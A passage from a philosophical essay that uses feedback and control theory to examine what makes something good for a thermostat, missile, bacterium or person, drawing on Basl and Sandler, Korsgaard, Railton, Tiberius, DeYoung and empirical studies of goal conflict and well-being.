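Value-free naturalists can also accept that goals depend on benefits, but deny that benefits lie outside science. Bedau says it isn't very controversial that we can find out by investigation whether water makes a plant healthier. If so, a biologist could presumably replace the word "good" in the definition of a goal with a description of what happens to the plant. Bedau's argument leaves this possibility open, since he doesn't commit to any theory of value.

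Nguyen thinks such a replacement would fail, because a part of a living thing has a function only if what it does is good for that thing. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, since the noise does the person no good. But it seems we can draw the same distinction using natural selection, without mentioning the good. Animals have hearts because hearts pumped blood in their ancestors, not because they made a noise.

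Explaining a thing's good by its natural purpose, as some philosophers do, would also be circular if Bedau is right that purpose depends on good. He doesn't find this very worrying, since theories can be informative when taken together. That is fair, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a missile has a good. They need a test that doesn't mention goals or goods, such as one based on the missile's history or on how it stays in existence.

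### A history of selection

The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler, whom Nguyen criticises, derive an organism's ends from its evolutionary history. Flowers produce nectar because, in earlier plants, nectar attracted animals that spread the pollen. Basl and Sandler infer that nectar's end is to attract pollinators, and that whatever helps an organism achieve its ends is good for it. On their view, acid rain is bad for a sugar maple even if nobody knows the tree exists. Although the tree doesn't care about the rain, they argue that it can still have interests, because only taking an interest requires a mind.

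Only some kinds of history give a thing a purpose. The philosopher Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose and is knocked out by the gas before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, but releasing gas isn't its purpose. Basl and Sandler answer that an effect is a thing's purpose only if it explains why the thing came into existence, and releasing gas explains only why the leak is still there.

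People choose the parts of machines for their effects too. A car has wheels because they let it carry people. If a history of selection gives a maple a good of its own, it seems to give one to a car, and Basl and Sandler looked for a difference that would block this conclusion. Saying that the maple is alive only restates the difference. Responding to changes and trying to repair oneself are not unique to living things, since a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and removes viruses. Being made for human use doesn't rule out having a good of one's own, since people bred sheepdogs for use and a broken leg is still bad for a sheepdog. A goal can also come from other people's intentions, as a machine's does, and still be one's own. If parents arranged their child's genes and upbringing to make her want to be a musician, the ambition would still be hers.

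Basl and Sandler therefore accept that thermostats and bombs have a good of their own, and that bacteria built from scratch in a laboratory would too. On their view, soaking in water would still be bad for a cast-iron pan if human beings died out. They add that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone has to take the pan's good into account.

The musician is the weakest of these comparisons. The child wants something and minds not getting it, and the example shows that her want can be her own wherever it came from, but not that a pan, which never wanted anything, has a good. The account also oddly implies that the missile's good is to hit its target and explode, and that many safe years in a warehouse do nothing for it. But something similar happens in some species, where animals breed once and then die from very high levels of stress hormones, which probably help them keep up the effort of mating.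 Nguyen thinks the hormones are good for the animal in one respect, because they help it reproduce.

If goals depend on history, a heater that came together by accident has none. Similarly, on Basl and Sandler's account, nothing is good or bad for a flower that came together by pure chance, even if it is identical to an ordinary flower. They accept this, mainly because they know of no other explanation of how a tree can have interests.

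Nguyen offers a less fanciful case. Steen Rasmussen's team has been trying to build a minimal living cell out of lifeless molecules. By 2016 they had made containers that grew and multiplied with the help of a simple metabolism, but they hadn't yet found an effective way for the DNA to copy itself. Nguyen imagines a biologist, Alice, who has built hundreds of complete cells. After a blow to the head, she mixes up which part takes in food and which stores information, but she still remembers how to assemble a cell. In her next cell, which Nguyen calls Steve, the part that takes in food has no ancestors, and nobody intended it to do that job. It still keeps Steve alive, so Nguyen concludes that it has a function without any selection.

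Steve may have more of a history than this suggests. Alice is following a recipe that she presumably kept because the cells she made with it had lived, which is a kind of selection. The chance flower is a clearer example because it has no such history.

Bedau also imagined a case of selection without any good. Nguyen reports that in this case, a population of crystals evolves by natural selection in a lifeless world, where nothing happens for the sake of anything. A defender of the historical account could add that selection produces a good only in living things, but would then have to explain what being alive contributes.

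### Staying in existence

A marble stays where it is if nobody touches it, but a bacterium without food eventually falls apart, because only its own activity brings in the energy and material it needs. In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard traced norms to this difference. On their account, a process works well when it helps to maintain the system it belongs to, and if enough processes fail, the system ceases to exist. The flower that came together by chance meets this standard on its first day, because its processes already help to maintain it.

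A candle flame partly maintains itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax and draws in fresh air. Bickhard distinguished the flame from a bacterium, which does different things in different conditions. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar is increasing and tumbles when it isn't, whereas a flame can't change what it does when it is running out of wax. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), require the system to contain different parts that contribute in different ways, and to produce and maintain those parts itself. For example, the heart pumps the blood that keeps the body alive, and the body maintains the heart. A thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because keeping the room warm does nothing to produce or maintain the thermostat.

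If a thing's good is just to keep existing, it is hard to see how anything could go badly for a creature that is still alive. Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert addressed this problem in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2014) by simulating a minimal metabolism with a mechanism that moves it up a chemical gradient. While alive, this simulated organism can be in a viable region, where it will survive if conditions stay the same, or in a precarious region, where it will die unless they change. In the precarious region, the norm is the change in its surroundings that would bring it back to the viable region. The organism follows the norm when the effects of its behaviour correlate positively with that change.

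An even simpler imaginary cell gives an idea of the numbers. Let m be the amount of a catalyst that helps the cell make more of the same catalyst, and let F be the richness of the food around it:

rate of change of m = F × m²/(1 + m²) − m

The first term is what the cell makes, and the second is what it loses by decay. When F is 2.5, a cell with 0.8 units makes about 0.98 and loses 0.8, so it grows until it settles at 2 units. A cell with 0.4 units makes only 0.34 and loses 0.4. It is still alive but will die unless F rises above 2.9, so its norm is to get a little over 0.4 more food. For a cell with 0.25 units, the norm is 1.75 more. Swimming towards richer water follows the norm, and swimming away violates it. The calculation doesn't refer to a dial, a designer or an ancestor.

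We can calculate how much food the cell needs to survive, but this doesn't show that dying is bad for the cell. We could also calculate how much air a flame needs, or how much water sustains the vortex in Bedau's bath, but Bedau would deny that either has interests. Requiring different parts excludes the flame and the vortex, but it is unclear why having different parts should make a thing capable of being better or worse off. The animals that die after mating also fit this account badly, since their hormones destroy them instead of maintaining them. We could say that the organisation to be maintained includes their offspring, but then what maintains it may be very bad for the parent.

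### Experiencing one's own condition

The moral philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that everything good is good for someone. She acknowledges an apparent exception in *On Having a Good* (2014). A world full of happy people and animals seems better than a world full of miserable ones, even if the two worlds contain different individuals, so that it isn't better for anyone. She still holds her view in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), so she has to explain which beings things can be good for.

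Korsgaard's answer in *The Human Good* combines self-maintenance with feeling. In her account, an animal maintains itself by moving around, guided by perception. It finds what is good for it pleasant and what is bad for it unpleasant, and it enjoys being in good condition. An animal without these responses would not survive. Korsgaard therefore treats a pleasant state of mind as the animal's perception of its own good condition. In the terms of a feedback loop, feeling would be a sensor for how well the whole animal is working, whereas a thermostat's sensor measures the temperature of the room.

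Feelings can be inaccurate sensors of how well someone is functioning. Heroin can feel wonderful to someone whose health is collapsing, and people in good physical health can be miserable for months. Korsgaard could say that misery is a failure to function well, but if unhappy people malfunction by definition, the connection between feeling and functioning is less informative. Feeling may also be enough to give a being a good of its own, even without self-maintenance. A being that felt pain but could do nothing to maintain itself would surely be badly off while the pain lasted.

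Korsgaard's conditions don't exclude machines as such. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she writes that a conscious machine would be an animal by her definition if its pleasant and unpleasant experiences guided it towards its own functional good.

In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) objects that organisms can seek their own good without feeling anything. When researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses, the flowers made sweeter nectar within three minutes, which probably improves their chances of cross-pollination. Higher-pitched sounds had no effect. Godfrey-Smith doubts that plants feel anything, because he connects feeling with nervous systems, but he thinks the primrose is seeking a good of its own, which doesn't depend on anyone observing it. Korsgaard partly concedes this, writing that if plants differ from animals only in degree, they might be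 agents in a very elementary sense and have a good of the kind that matters morally.

A microphone connected to a syrup pump could also respond to bees, so if the nectar is good for the primrose, the response itself can't be the reason. Self-maintenance probably isn't the reason either, because pollination doesn't keep the plant alive. Godfrey-Smith's example therefore seems to need the historical account or something like it.

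Feeling may also be more widespread than people used to think. In one experiment, bumblebees avoided hot feeders, but less so when those feeders offered sweeter syrup than the cool ones. Godfrey-Smith treats such trade-offs as good, though not decisive, evidence of pain. If bees can feel, they would have a good on Korsgaard's account, but bacteria still would not. Godfrey-Smith also expects that artificial systems built more like brains will soon be borderline cases of feeling.

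### Four cases compared

All these accounts give a person a good, but they disagree about the other three cases.

| What gives a system a good | Thermostat | Missile | Bacterium | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A history of selection | Yes: controlling the temperature | Yes: hitting its target | Yes: whatever serves the ends its parts evolved for | Yes: the same, and also what the person wants |
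| Self-maintenance | No | No | Yes: whatever helps to maintain it | Yes: at least whatever helps to maintain the body |
| Self-maintenance with feeling | No | No | No, unless it can feel | Yes: being in good condition and enjoying it |

A system's goal can conflict with its good. Suppose a missile could refuel and repair itself for years, with parts that maintained one another as an animal's organs do. On the self-maintenance account, it would begin to have a good, consisting of things like fuel and repairs. But it would still steer toward an aircraft, and reaching the aircraft would be the worst thing that could happen to it. Korsgaard would presumably agree if the missile also felt damage as unpleasant. Only the historical account makes the collision good for the missile. On the other two accounts, a system's good doesn't come from the reference values in its control loops, so an observer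 who knew all those values might still not know what was good for the system.

The disagreement about the bacterium is partly about what we want the word "good" to explain. When a biologist says that oxygen is good for certain bacteria, the self-maintenance account seems to capture everything the biologist means. Someone who wonders whether to feel sorry for a bacterium is asking a different question, and Korsgaard's account is more plausible for that question.

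### From a good to moral standing

Many philosophers think a being deserves moral consideration if and only if it can feel. Kenneth Goodpaster rejected this in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) and argued that being alive is enough. A tree needs sun and water, and he saw nothing absurd in speaking up for those needs when a developer wants to pave the ground around it. He also suggested that the capacity for pleasure and pain evolved because it helps animals avoid threats to life, and so may be secondary to something more important.

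Goodpaster borrowed his definition of life from Kenneth Sayre's *Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1976). According to Sayre, a living system keeps its entropy low, which means roughly that it stays highly ordered while other things drift into disorder. It gets the energy for this through metabolism and uses feedback to stay in balance with its surroundings. Goodpaster thought the definition suggested that morality is fundamentally about respect for self-sustaining organisation.

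A thermostat has feedback but no metabolism, and a missile burns fuel without gathering any, so neither is alive by Sayre's definition. A bacterium is alive, so in Goodpaster's view it counts morally. But he separated whether a being counts from how much it counts, so someone can accept his view and still take antibiotics.

Cybernetics provides only the biological part of this argument. Sayre's definition describes how living things stay ordered, and Goodpaster adds that we should respect such order. Basl and Sandler think that a thing can have a good of its own without our being obliged to respect it. Godfrey-Smith holds that people discover which beings can feel but decide which ones to give moral consideration, and that these decisions can be more or less reasonable.

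Goodpaster's point about evolution doesn't close this gap. If pleasure and pain matter less than life because they evolved to protect it, then life should matter less than reproduction, since the traits that keep animals alive spread by helping them leave descendants. The same reasoning implies that a person who never has children survives without fulfilling the purpose of survival.

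## Can feedback on a person's wants show what is good for that person?

In every account in the last section, people have a good of their own, but none settles what it consists of beyond things like health and enjoyment. Perhaps something is good for a person whenever it satisfies one of their wants. If wants are reference values, as they seemed to be for the woman in the shower, a person's life would then go well to the extent that its errors were small.

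But people can want things that are bad for them. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius gives the example of someone with anorexia who wants above all to be thin. Every lost kilogram brings this person closer to the goal, and the feedback loop may work perfectly until they die. Tiberius also points out that parents try to bring up their children to want the right things. If satisfying any want were good, it would be hard to say what the right things were.

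A defender of the simple view can answer that a want is bad when satisfying it frustrates too many others. A man who gets drunk every night is getting what he wants, but if he loses his job and his marriage because of it, he will probably get much less of what he wants over his lifetime. This reply, which Tiberius acknowledges, doesn't help with a drinker who has lost interest in everything except drink and has plenty of it.

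Two important wants can also conflict. Tiberius describes Joe, a gay evangelical Christian who cares deeply about his church, which completely rejects his sexuality. If he also wants a romantic relationship, satisfying either want will frustrate the other. Knowing how strong each want is doesn't seem enough to tell us which he would be better off giving up.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Many bad wants come from ignorance, and the philosopher Peter Railton starts with such a case in *Moral Realism* (1986). He first discusses what he calls non-moral good, meaning what is good for a person, and leaves moral rightness for later in the paper.

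Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad. His stomach is upset, and he craves a familiar glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and no faults in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would soon improve Lonnie's condition, and he knows how little Lonnie would enjoy them. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want to desire clear fluids rather than milk once he was there.

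Railton turns the story into a definition, which goes roughly as follows for any person A:

1. Give A full information and perfect reasoning, and call the result A+.
2. Ask what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
3. Identify the facts about A and his circumstances that lead A+ to this answer. These facts are A's objective interest.
4. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A.

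The second step concerns what A+ would want his ignorant self to want, not what A+ wants for himself, because their needs may differ. For example, A+ has no use for a guidebook, since he already knows everything in it, but he might well want his ignorant self to want one.

The third step keeps A's good from depending on the opinion of an imaginary person. Railton compares the case to radioactive decay. Suppose an ideally informed physicist would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample. The laws of physics and the state of the sample make the probability one fifth, and the physicist's judgement only reflects this. Likewise, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, his digestion and what is available nearby. Lonnie-Plus would recommend them because they are good for Lonnie.

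Railton also distinguishes "a good for A" from "the good for A". Something is a good for A if A+, considering that thing alone, would want A to want it. The good for A is what A+ would favour on balance. The familiar taste of milk would give Lonnie some comfort, which is presumably a good for him, but clear fluids are still better for him overall. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally attractive, in which case more than one way of living would be best for A.

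Lonnie wants milk, so he may wonder why he should care what Lonnie-Plus thinks. Railton answers that people who doubt whether something is good for them usually suspect that they know too little or haven't thought clearly. If Lonnie became vividly convinced that he wouldn't want milk if he knew all the facts, he would normally feel that this counted against drinking it. Railton grants that Lonnie's craving might persist, and that logic and reason need not compel him to change his mind.

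### How wants come to follow interests

Railton holds that facts about a person's good can explain something only if they exist whether or not anyone believes in them and can influence what people perceive, think and do. He calls the second condition feedback.

In his simple example of such an explanation, Tad is as dehydrated as Lonnie, but he wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad recovers while Lonnie remains listless, because Tad's wants match his interests better. The explanation wouldn't work if it referred only to what the two men believe, because milk would still make Lonnie ill even if he convinced himself that he needed it.

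Railton thinks that experience tends to bring people's wants closer to their interests, through what he calls the wants/interests mechanism. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he then buys some 7-Up, and by the next morning he feels much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or something like it. After several trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he feels this way and no longer wants milk, though he may never learn that he was dehydrated.

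Ashby's kitten learned to sit at the right distance from the fire in much the same way. But in Lonnie's case a reference value changes, since he ends up wanting a different drink.

The mechanism can work for more than bodily needs. Railton mentions a student who expects to become a mathematician, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. A worker promoted to management may be less inclined to respond to shop-floor complaints than he once wanted managers to be.

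Railton's main argument that such a mechanism exists comes from evolution. People rely mostly on wants rather than instincts. If they had not tended to feel better when they met their essential needs, they would have had trouble learning to want food, company and rest, and would probably have died out. He says this argument has the same "breezy plausibility" as the one that human eyes should be able to detect things the size of our predators and prey. The argument supports the claim that the mechanism works well enough for survival, but not that it is accurate about everything that matters to people.

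He draws four predictions from it, all with the proviso that other things are equal:

- People are usually better judges of their own interests than others are.
- People learn more about their interests as they gain experience and general knowledge.
- People with similar personalities and social positions tend to have similar values.
- People agree most about what is desirable in matters where they are most alike and where trial and error works well.

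Railton doesn't vouch for these predictions, though he counts their fit with what most people already believe in their favour. That is fairly weak support, because other theories predict the same things. For example, if only pleasure were good for people, we would still expect them to be good judges of their own interests, since they can feel their own pleasure.

### Why the mechanism often fails

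Railton calls the mechanism unreliable. He writes that people's wants can differ from their interests by any amount, and that many people live a normal lifespan without recognising some of their most basic interests.

One cause is too few trials. Suppose that clear fluids make Lonnie feel better by morning 80 percent of the time, and milk 40 percent of the time. If he tries each once, there is a 52 percent chance that milk will do at least as well as clear fluids. If he tries each five times, the chance falls to 14 percent. People can try many drinks, but they can try only a few careers, and hardly anyone can raise several families to compare ways of doing it.

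Delay can also make feedback a poor guide to what is good for a person. Railton expects feedback to be less reliable when the link between a want and its results is indirect. He notes that sugar consumption keeps rising even in societies where people know it is a health hazard. Sugar tastes good at once, while the harm comes years later and could have had other causes, so experience mostly strengthens the want. People also evolved in conditions very different from today's, and Railton thinks this could lead them to aim at things that don't give them the most pleasure.

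Culture makes up for some of these limits, because people can learn from the experience of earlier generations. But Railton says culture also gives people wants that conflict with their interests. If everyone around Lonnie believed that milk settles an upset stomach, he might think he was getting worse because he had drunk too little of it.

Feedback gives a person evidence about what is good for them, but that evidence can mislead, so feedback cannot define their good. If the good were whatever a person came to want through trial and error, trial and error could never lead anyone to want the wrong thing. In Railton's theory, clear fluids are good for Lonnie, who is dehydrated and craves milk, because of facts about his body and situation. They would have been good for him even if he had never tasted any. Suppose that milk had made him feel better for an hour while worsening his dehydration.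 Feedback would then have strengthened his craving, even though milk was bad for him.

### Can a fully informed person give good advice?

Lonnie's case is easy, because nearly everyone wants to be healthy, and someone who knows about dehydration can work out the rest. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks about things that are good in themselves for only some people. David is miserable in a foreign country and thinks of turning on the radio, although there is only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. Suppose listening to music is good in itself for David. Zhuang asks whether we could tell that a fully informed David would want the actual David to want to go to the festival, and argues that every answer raises a problem for Railton.

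If we can't tell, Zhuang thinks the theory is probably circular, because what is good for David then depends on what David himself would think good. This doesn't seem to follow. Fresh fruit was good for sailors with scurvy long before anyone knew why, and there may be similar undiscovered facts about David. Zhuang anticipates this reply and objects that it doesn't explain David's liking for music. That is a fair complaint, since Railton doesn't specify which facts make music good for one person and not for another, but a missing explanation doesn't make the theory circular.

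Perhaps we can tell because David already loves music. Zhuang objects that David's good then depends on his present state of mind, and that people who have never heard music may turn out to love it. Railton can accept both points. He claims only that a person's good is independent of what anyone thinks about it, not that it is independent of the person's psychology. He compares it to a person's weight, which depends partly on past choices but not on what the person would like it to be. Someone who has never heard music may also have a temperament that would make them love it.

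Or perhaps we can tell because a fully informed David would be a music lover. Zhuang asks how the festival then benefits the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears music. Railton designed his definition to avoid this problem by requiring the fully informed David to consider what he would want in the actual David's place. Similarly, someone who knows a lot about wine wouldn't recommend an expensive bottle to a friend who can't taste the difference. But Railton admits that a fully informed person may find it psychologically impossible to set his own desires aside, which makes Zhuang's third objection the hardest to answer.

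Zhuang suggests that Lonnie's case seems clearer only because we share his interest in health and can guess what Lonnie-Plus would want. This is probably true, and it shows that we use our own wants as evidence about what is good for other people. It doesn't show that what is good for them depends on our guesses.

In Zhuang's summary, Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an idealized person such as A+ would struggle to compare all the outcomes and experiences open to them. David Sobel had argued in 1994 that theories like Railton's overlook psychological and cultural limits that keep us from measuring different lives on a single scale.

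Suppose a young woman could become either a nun or a stockbroker. To know what each life would be like from the inside, her fully informed self would have to understand prayer as a believer does and also understand life without belief. She could perhaps imagine one life and then the other, but the order might affect her verdict. Railton saw this difficulty and suggested that we could build up A+'s wants from a series of small changes in belief, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him, provided that the order of the changes makes no difference, which he called a big "if". He also suggested that people with the same beliefs tend to have similar desires, so A+'s beliefs might largely determine what A+ wants. Although that may be true of people who disagree about whether milk is good for an upset stomach, it is less plausible for the nun and the stockbroker, who could agree about every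 fact concerning money and still feel differently about it.

These doubts weaken Railton's account of the good for A more than his account of a good for A. Lonnie-Plus needs only a few facts to recommend clear fluids, whereas advising someone on which whole life is best would require the kind of comparison that Sobel and Rosati questioned.

### Values that fit together

Tiberius agrees with Railton that people can be wrong about their good, but her theory has no fully informed adviser. She starts from what people value, and valuing something takes more than wanting it. In her account, people value something when they have emotions and motivations towards it that fit together and see it as relevant to how their lives are going. A woman who values being a parent makes plans that include her child, enjoys their time together, is disappointed to miss a ballet recital, and considers how she is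 doing as a parent when she judges her own life.

According to Tiberius, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her emotionally, that she can fulfil alongside one another, and that she sees as making her life go well. A person can feel that she has fulfilled a value when she hasn't, as when a father wrongly believes that he is a good parent.

Under this theory, we can criticise the aims of someone with anorexia without relying on an outsider's values. Being thin competes with health, and eventually with staying alive, which the person needs for everything else they value. Tiberius also discusses Jane, who values creativity and has devoted herself to writing novels but has no talent for it. She might fulfil the same value better through another art. But Tiberius warns that people often can't tell what would be better for a friend, and that they may lose the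 friend's trust by criticising too much.

The American psychologist Colin DeYoung proposed a similar idea in his theory of personality, which is based on cybernetics. DeYoung (2014) describes people as having goals, interpretations of their present situation, and strategies for getting from that situation to their goals. If a hungry man finds nothing he wants in the refrigerator, he can change only his strategy and go to a restaurant. If he loses his job or his marriage, he may have to give up goals that had organised much of his life, and for a while he may not know what is happening or what to do. He recovers by exploring until he finds new goals, interpretations and strategies that work.

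DeYoung expects people to have the highest and most lasting well-being when these parts of their personality are well integrated, meaning that the parts conflict as little as possible with one another, with the person's traits and with innate needs. Suppose Bob wants to spend 60 of his 112 waking hours each week at work and 60 with his family. He will fall at least 8 hours short of his targets in total, and any extra hour with his family will have to come from his work. He could integrate these goals by finding a job that takes less time, changing one of the targets, or running a business with his wife.

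DeYoung thinks complete integration is impossible because people have no single highest goal that all their other goals serve, so they have to compromise. They may also have unconscious goals that differ from their conscious ones. DeYoung recommends taking seriously the feelings that arise when something goes wrong. In one of his experiments, people's faces showed that they had noticed something that didn't fit, whether or not they were prone to self-deception, but the self-deceivers took longer to classify it. They seemed to receive the feedback normally but to be slow to use it.

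DeYoung and Tiberius later combined their theories in *Value Fulfillment from a Cybernetic Perspective* (2022), which defines well-being as the fulfilment of psychologically integrated values. On this view, someone with perfectly compatible values who fails at all of them isn't doing well, and neither is someone who succeeds at one value by ruining the rest. Because people can have different values, the theory doesn't require everyone to pursue the same goods.

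Railton treats Lonnie's feelings as a way for Lonnie to find out what is good for him, whereas DeYoung and Tiberius think that how well a person's emotions fit with their goals is part of what makes those goals good for them. Tiberius and the philosopher Jason Raibley have since gone further in a 2026 handbook chapter, which the University of Kansas describes in *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’*. They argue that it is directly good for people to care about something without inner conflict, so that their motivation, judgement and emotional feedback agree. Raibley gives the example of someone who could take their money to a casino, spend it on a status symbol or use it for a family holiday. If getting what one prefers were all that mattered, he says, all three could be equally good for that person.

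### Wellness as something people regulate

In DeYoung and Tiberius's theory, well-being consists in successfully pursuing things like work and friendship. Yu (2026), in *A Cybernetic Perspective on Psychological Wellness*, instead treats wellness as a target in its own right, a set of goal states that people actively regulate through feedback and what Yu calls feedforward and passive blocking.

A heated room can be kept warm in three ways. Feedback turns up the heater after the temperature falls. Feedforward turns it up in advance when frost is forecast. Thick walls block the cold passively, without any measurement. Similarly, someone who dreads a family dinner could calm down after an argument, plan beforehand what to say to a difficult uncle, or live too far away to be invited. Yu uses these mechanisms to bring together research on subjects such as mindfulness, coping in advance with expected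 trouble, and finding meaning in events.

A feedback account could be a good explanation of how people stay well without explaining what wellness is. For example, a man who has been miserable for years might regulate his mood around a low reference value, turning down invitations whenever his mood starts to rise above it. We would need some other reason, such as Railton's or DeYoung and Tiberius's, to say that this value is too low.

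If Yu is right and people keep their wellness as steady as Powers's volunteers kept the bar of light, a survey that compares many people at one time may find only a weak connection between their troubles and their wellness. Yu recommends following individuals over time instead.

### Does conflict between goals make people unhappy?

If integration is central to well-being, people whose goals conflict should be worse off. Studies have often found that they are, but the connection is sometimes very weak.

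In *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) surveyed 846 college students from 19 Chinese provinces. The students thought of their five most important goals and rated how much these had recently got in each other's way and how satisfied they were with their lives. The correlation between conflict and satisfaction was −0.07, so differences in conflict accounted for about half of one percent of the differences in satisfaction.

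Conflict was more strongly connected with mixed emotions (0.38), and students with more mixed emotions were somewhat less satisfied (−0.18). Once Sun and colleagues took mixed emotions into account, the remaining connection between conflict and satisfaction was practically zero (−0.01). They concluded that conflict lowers satisfaction only when it produces mixed emotions. That may be right, but the students answered all the questions at one time, and unhappy students might be more likely to notice conflicts. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* also predicted that goal conflict would reduce life satisfaction, but found no significant effect.

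Studies of distress have found clearer connections. The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* reports a survey of more than 200 young adults. Conflict between goals and mixed feelings about a single goal were each independently associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression. But neither predicted that the symptoms would get worse over the following month, a pattern that might have appeared if conflict were causing them.

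*The Take Control Course*, which describes a group therapy based on Powers's theory, reports that many studies link goal conflict to depression and anxiety, though a minority don't. The therapy's explanation is that conflict does harm mainly when it lasts. One client wanted to let her daughter do normal things but also to keep her safe, so she was reluctant to let her leave the house. Many parents balance the same two goals. If lasting conflict matters most, a questionnaire about the last few days could easily miss it.

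Some evidence also supports integration in a broader sense. *Components and correlates of personality coherence* (Fournier, 2022) measured several kinds of coherence, including how well people's goals fitted together and met their needs. Three such measures each predicted at least one good outcome, such as well-being, better than the main personality traits did alone.

DeYoung and Tiberius could accept a correlation of −0.07, because life satisfaction isn't what they mean by well-being. Yu could say that the students were successfully regulating their wellness despite the conflict. Both answers are reasonable, but if researchers explained every weak result in these ways, no survey could count against either theory. Researchers would learn more by following people over several years to see whether those who resolve a long-standing conflict do better afterwards than those who don't.

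### Lowering one's aims

An error can disappear because the world changes or because the reference value does. A girl whose village has no school may want to study at twelve and no longer want to at twenty. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit a person's opportunities. Her error is now zero, but it seems wrong to conclude that she is as well off as if she had gone to school.

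Severe depression raises the same problem. *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) observes that people with severe depression have almost no desires and that nearly all the desires they do have are satisfied, so a theory that measures well-being by satisfied desires seems to count them as fairly well off.

One reply is to count what people achieve and not just the errors they avoid. Someone who fulfils six of ten equally important values has then fulfilled six times as much as someone who fulfils the only value she has, even though the second person has no unfulfilled values. On Tiberius's theory, for example, the best life is the one with the most value fulfilment. Someone too depressed to have any goals gets zero on such a theory rather than a perfect score, but zero sounds neutral, and severe depression is much worse than neutral. In *Pain, Depression, and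 Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, Tiberius and DeYoung (2022) recognise this as a separate problem from pain, which they explain by people's aversions. DeYoung's earlier work suggests part of an answer, because he regards losing the ability to respond to rewards as a breakdown in the system that lets people pursue goals at all.

Counting achievements doesn't fully solve the problem of the village girl, since Tiberius asks for the most value fulfilment a person can get given her personality and environment. In a village without a school, the girl might get the most value fulfilment from a life in which she never wanted to study. Tiberius can add that being unable to study also makes it harder to fulfil other values that almost everyone has, such as health and security.

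Railton's definition has a similar difficulty. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's circumstances. In the girl's circumstances, her fully informed self might prefer her not to want schooling, because wanting it would only make her unhappy. Yet a school would clearly be good for her if someone built one. Railton could avoid this difficulty by asking what her fully informed self would want her to have, as well as what it would want her to want. The two questions have the same answer for Lonnie because he can buy a drink.

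Lowering one's aims isn't always bad. A runner with a ruined knee may be better off giving up marathons. The evidence suggests that having another aim helps. In *Goal adjustment capacities and health* (2017), which combines many studies, people who more readily took up new goals had better psychological health, with an average effect of 0.17. Among people at risk of depression, taking up new goals went with fewer symptoms (0.21), while giving up old ones went with very slightly more (0.04). *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* also finds that people who pursue goals more flexibly are more satisfied with their lives, with a correlation of 0.36 across 17 samples and more than 31,000 people. They weren't less persistent, though only three samples measured this. These results concern people who still have aims, so they don't show that someone could become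 well off by giving up one aim after another.

### A contented swindler

A man who cheats pensioners out of their savings might have well-integrated values. He enjoys his work, is good at it, has friends in the same business and never feels guilty. On DeYoung and Tiberius's definition, he seems to be doing well.

They could question whether many such people exist. Swindling makes it hard to have honest friendships, which most people value, and the swindler may be deceiving himself about how little he minds. Bradshaw et al. (2022) combined many studies and found that people who gave more priority to aims like money and fame tended to have lower well-being (a correlation of −0.22) and more ill-being (0.23). But correlations of this size allow many exceptions, and wanting to be rich is not the same as wanting to cheat people.

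Railton accepts that some people might by nature need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish, and writes that denying this would be wishful thinking. He would rather say that cruel desires are morally bad than that satisfying them could never be good for anyone. What benefits the swindler can still be a disaster for his victims.

DeYoung is less sure. He thinks that people whose goals, interpretations and strategies work well for them probably shouldn't count as dysfunctional, even if their traits are extreme. But he makes a possible exception for callous people who make good progress towards their goals, feel no distress and consistently harm others. If the only reason for the exception is that they harm others, it doesn't show whether the swindler's life is going badly for him.

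## Can facts about control show what anyone ought to do?

Suppose the swindler's life really is going well for him. Nearly everyone would still say he ought to stop cheating pensioners, and they wouldn't mean that stopping would get him more of what he wants. To show what he ought to do, facts about feedback have to support a conclusion that doesn't depend on his aims.

That takes several steps. Imagine a casino that keeps its gaming room at 21 °C because gamblers stay longest at that temperature. Each of these claims goes further than the one before:

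1. The control system holds the room at 21 °C.
2. The room ought to be at 21 °C if gamblers are to stay as long as possible.
3. Keeping gamblers at the tables as long as possible is worth doing.
4. Other people, such as the gamblers' families, have reason to respect that aim.

We can establish the first two claims with a thermometer and some facts about gamblers. Someone who opposes gambling can accept both claims and still deny that keeping people at the tables is worth doing. The casino's owner may think it is worth doing and still admit that a gambler's husband has no reason to go along with it.

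### The engineer's "ought"

Engineers often derive conditional "oughts". A heater with a gain of 100 leaves a cold room slightly below its dial setting. When the room would be at 5 °C without heating, the dial ought to be at 20.15 °C if the room is to be at exactly 20 °C. Engineers can calculate this from the equations for the loop without judging whether 20 °C is a good temperature.

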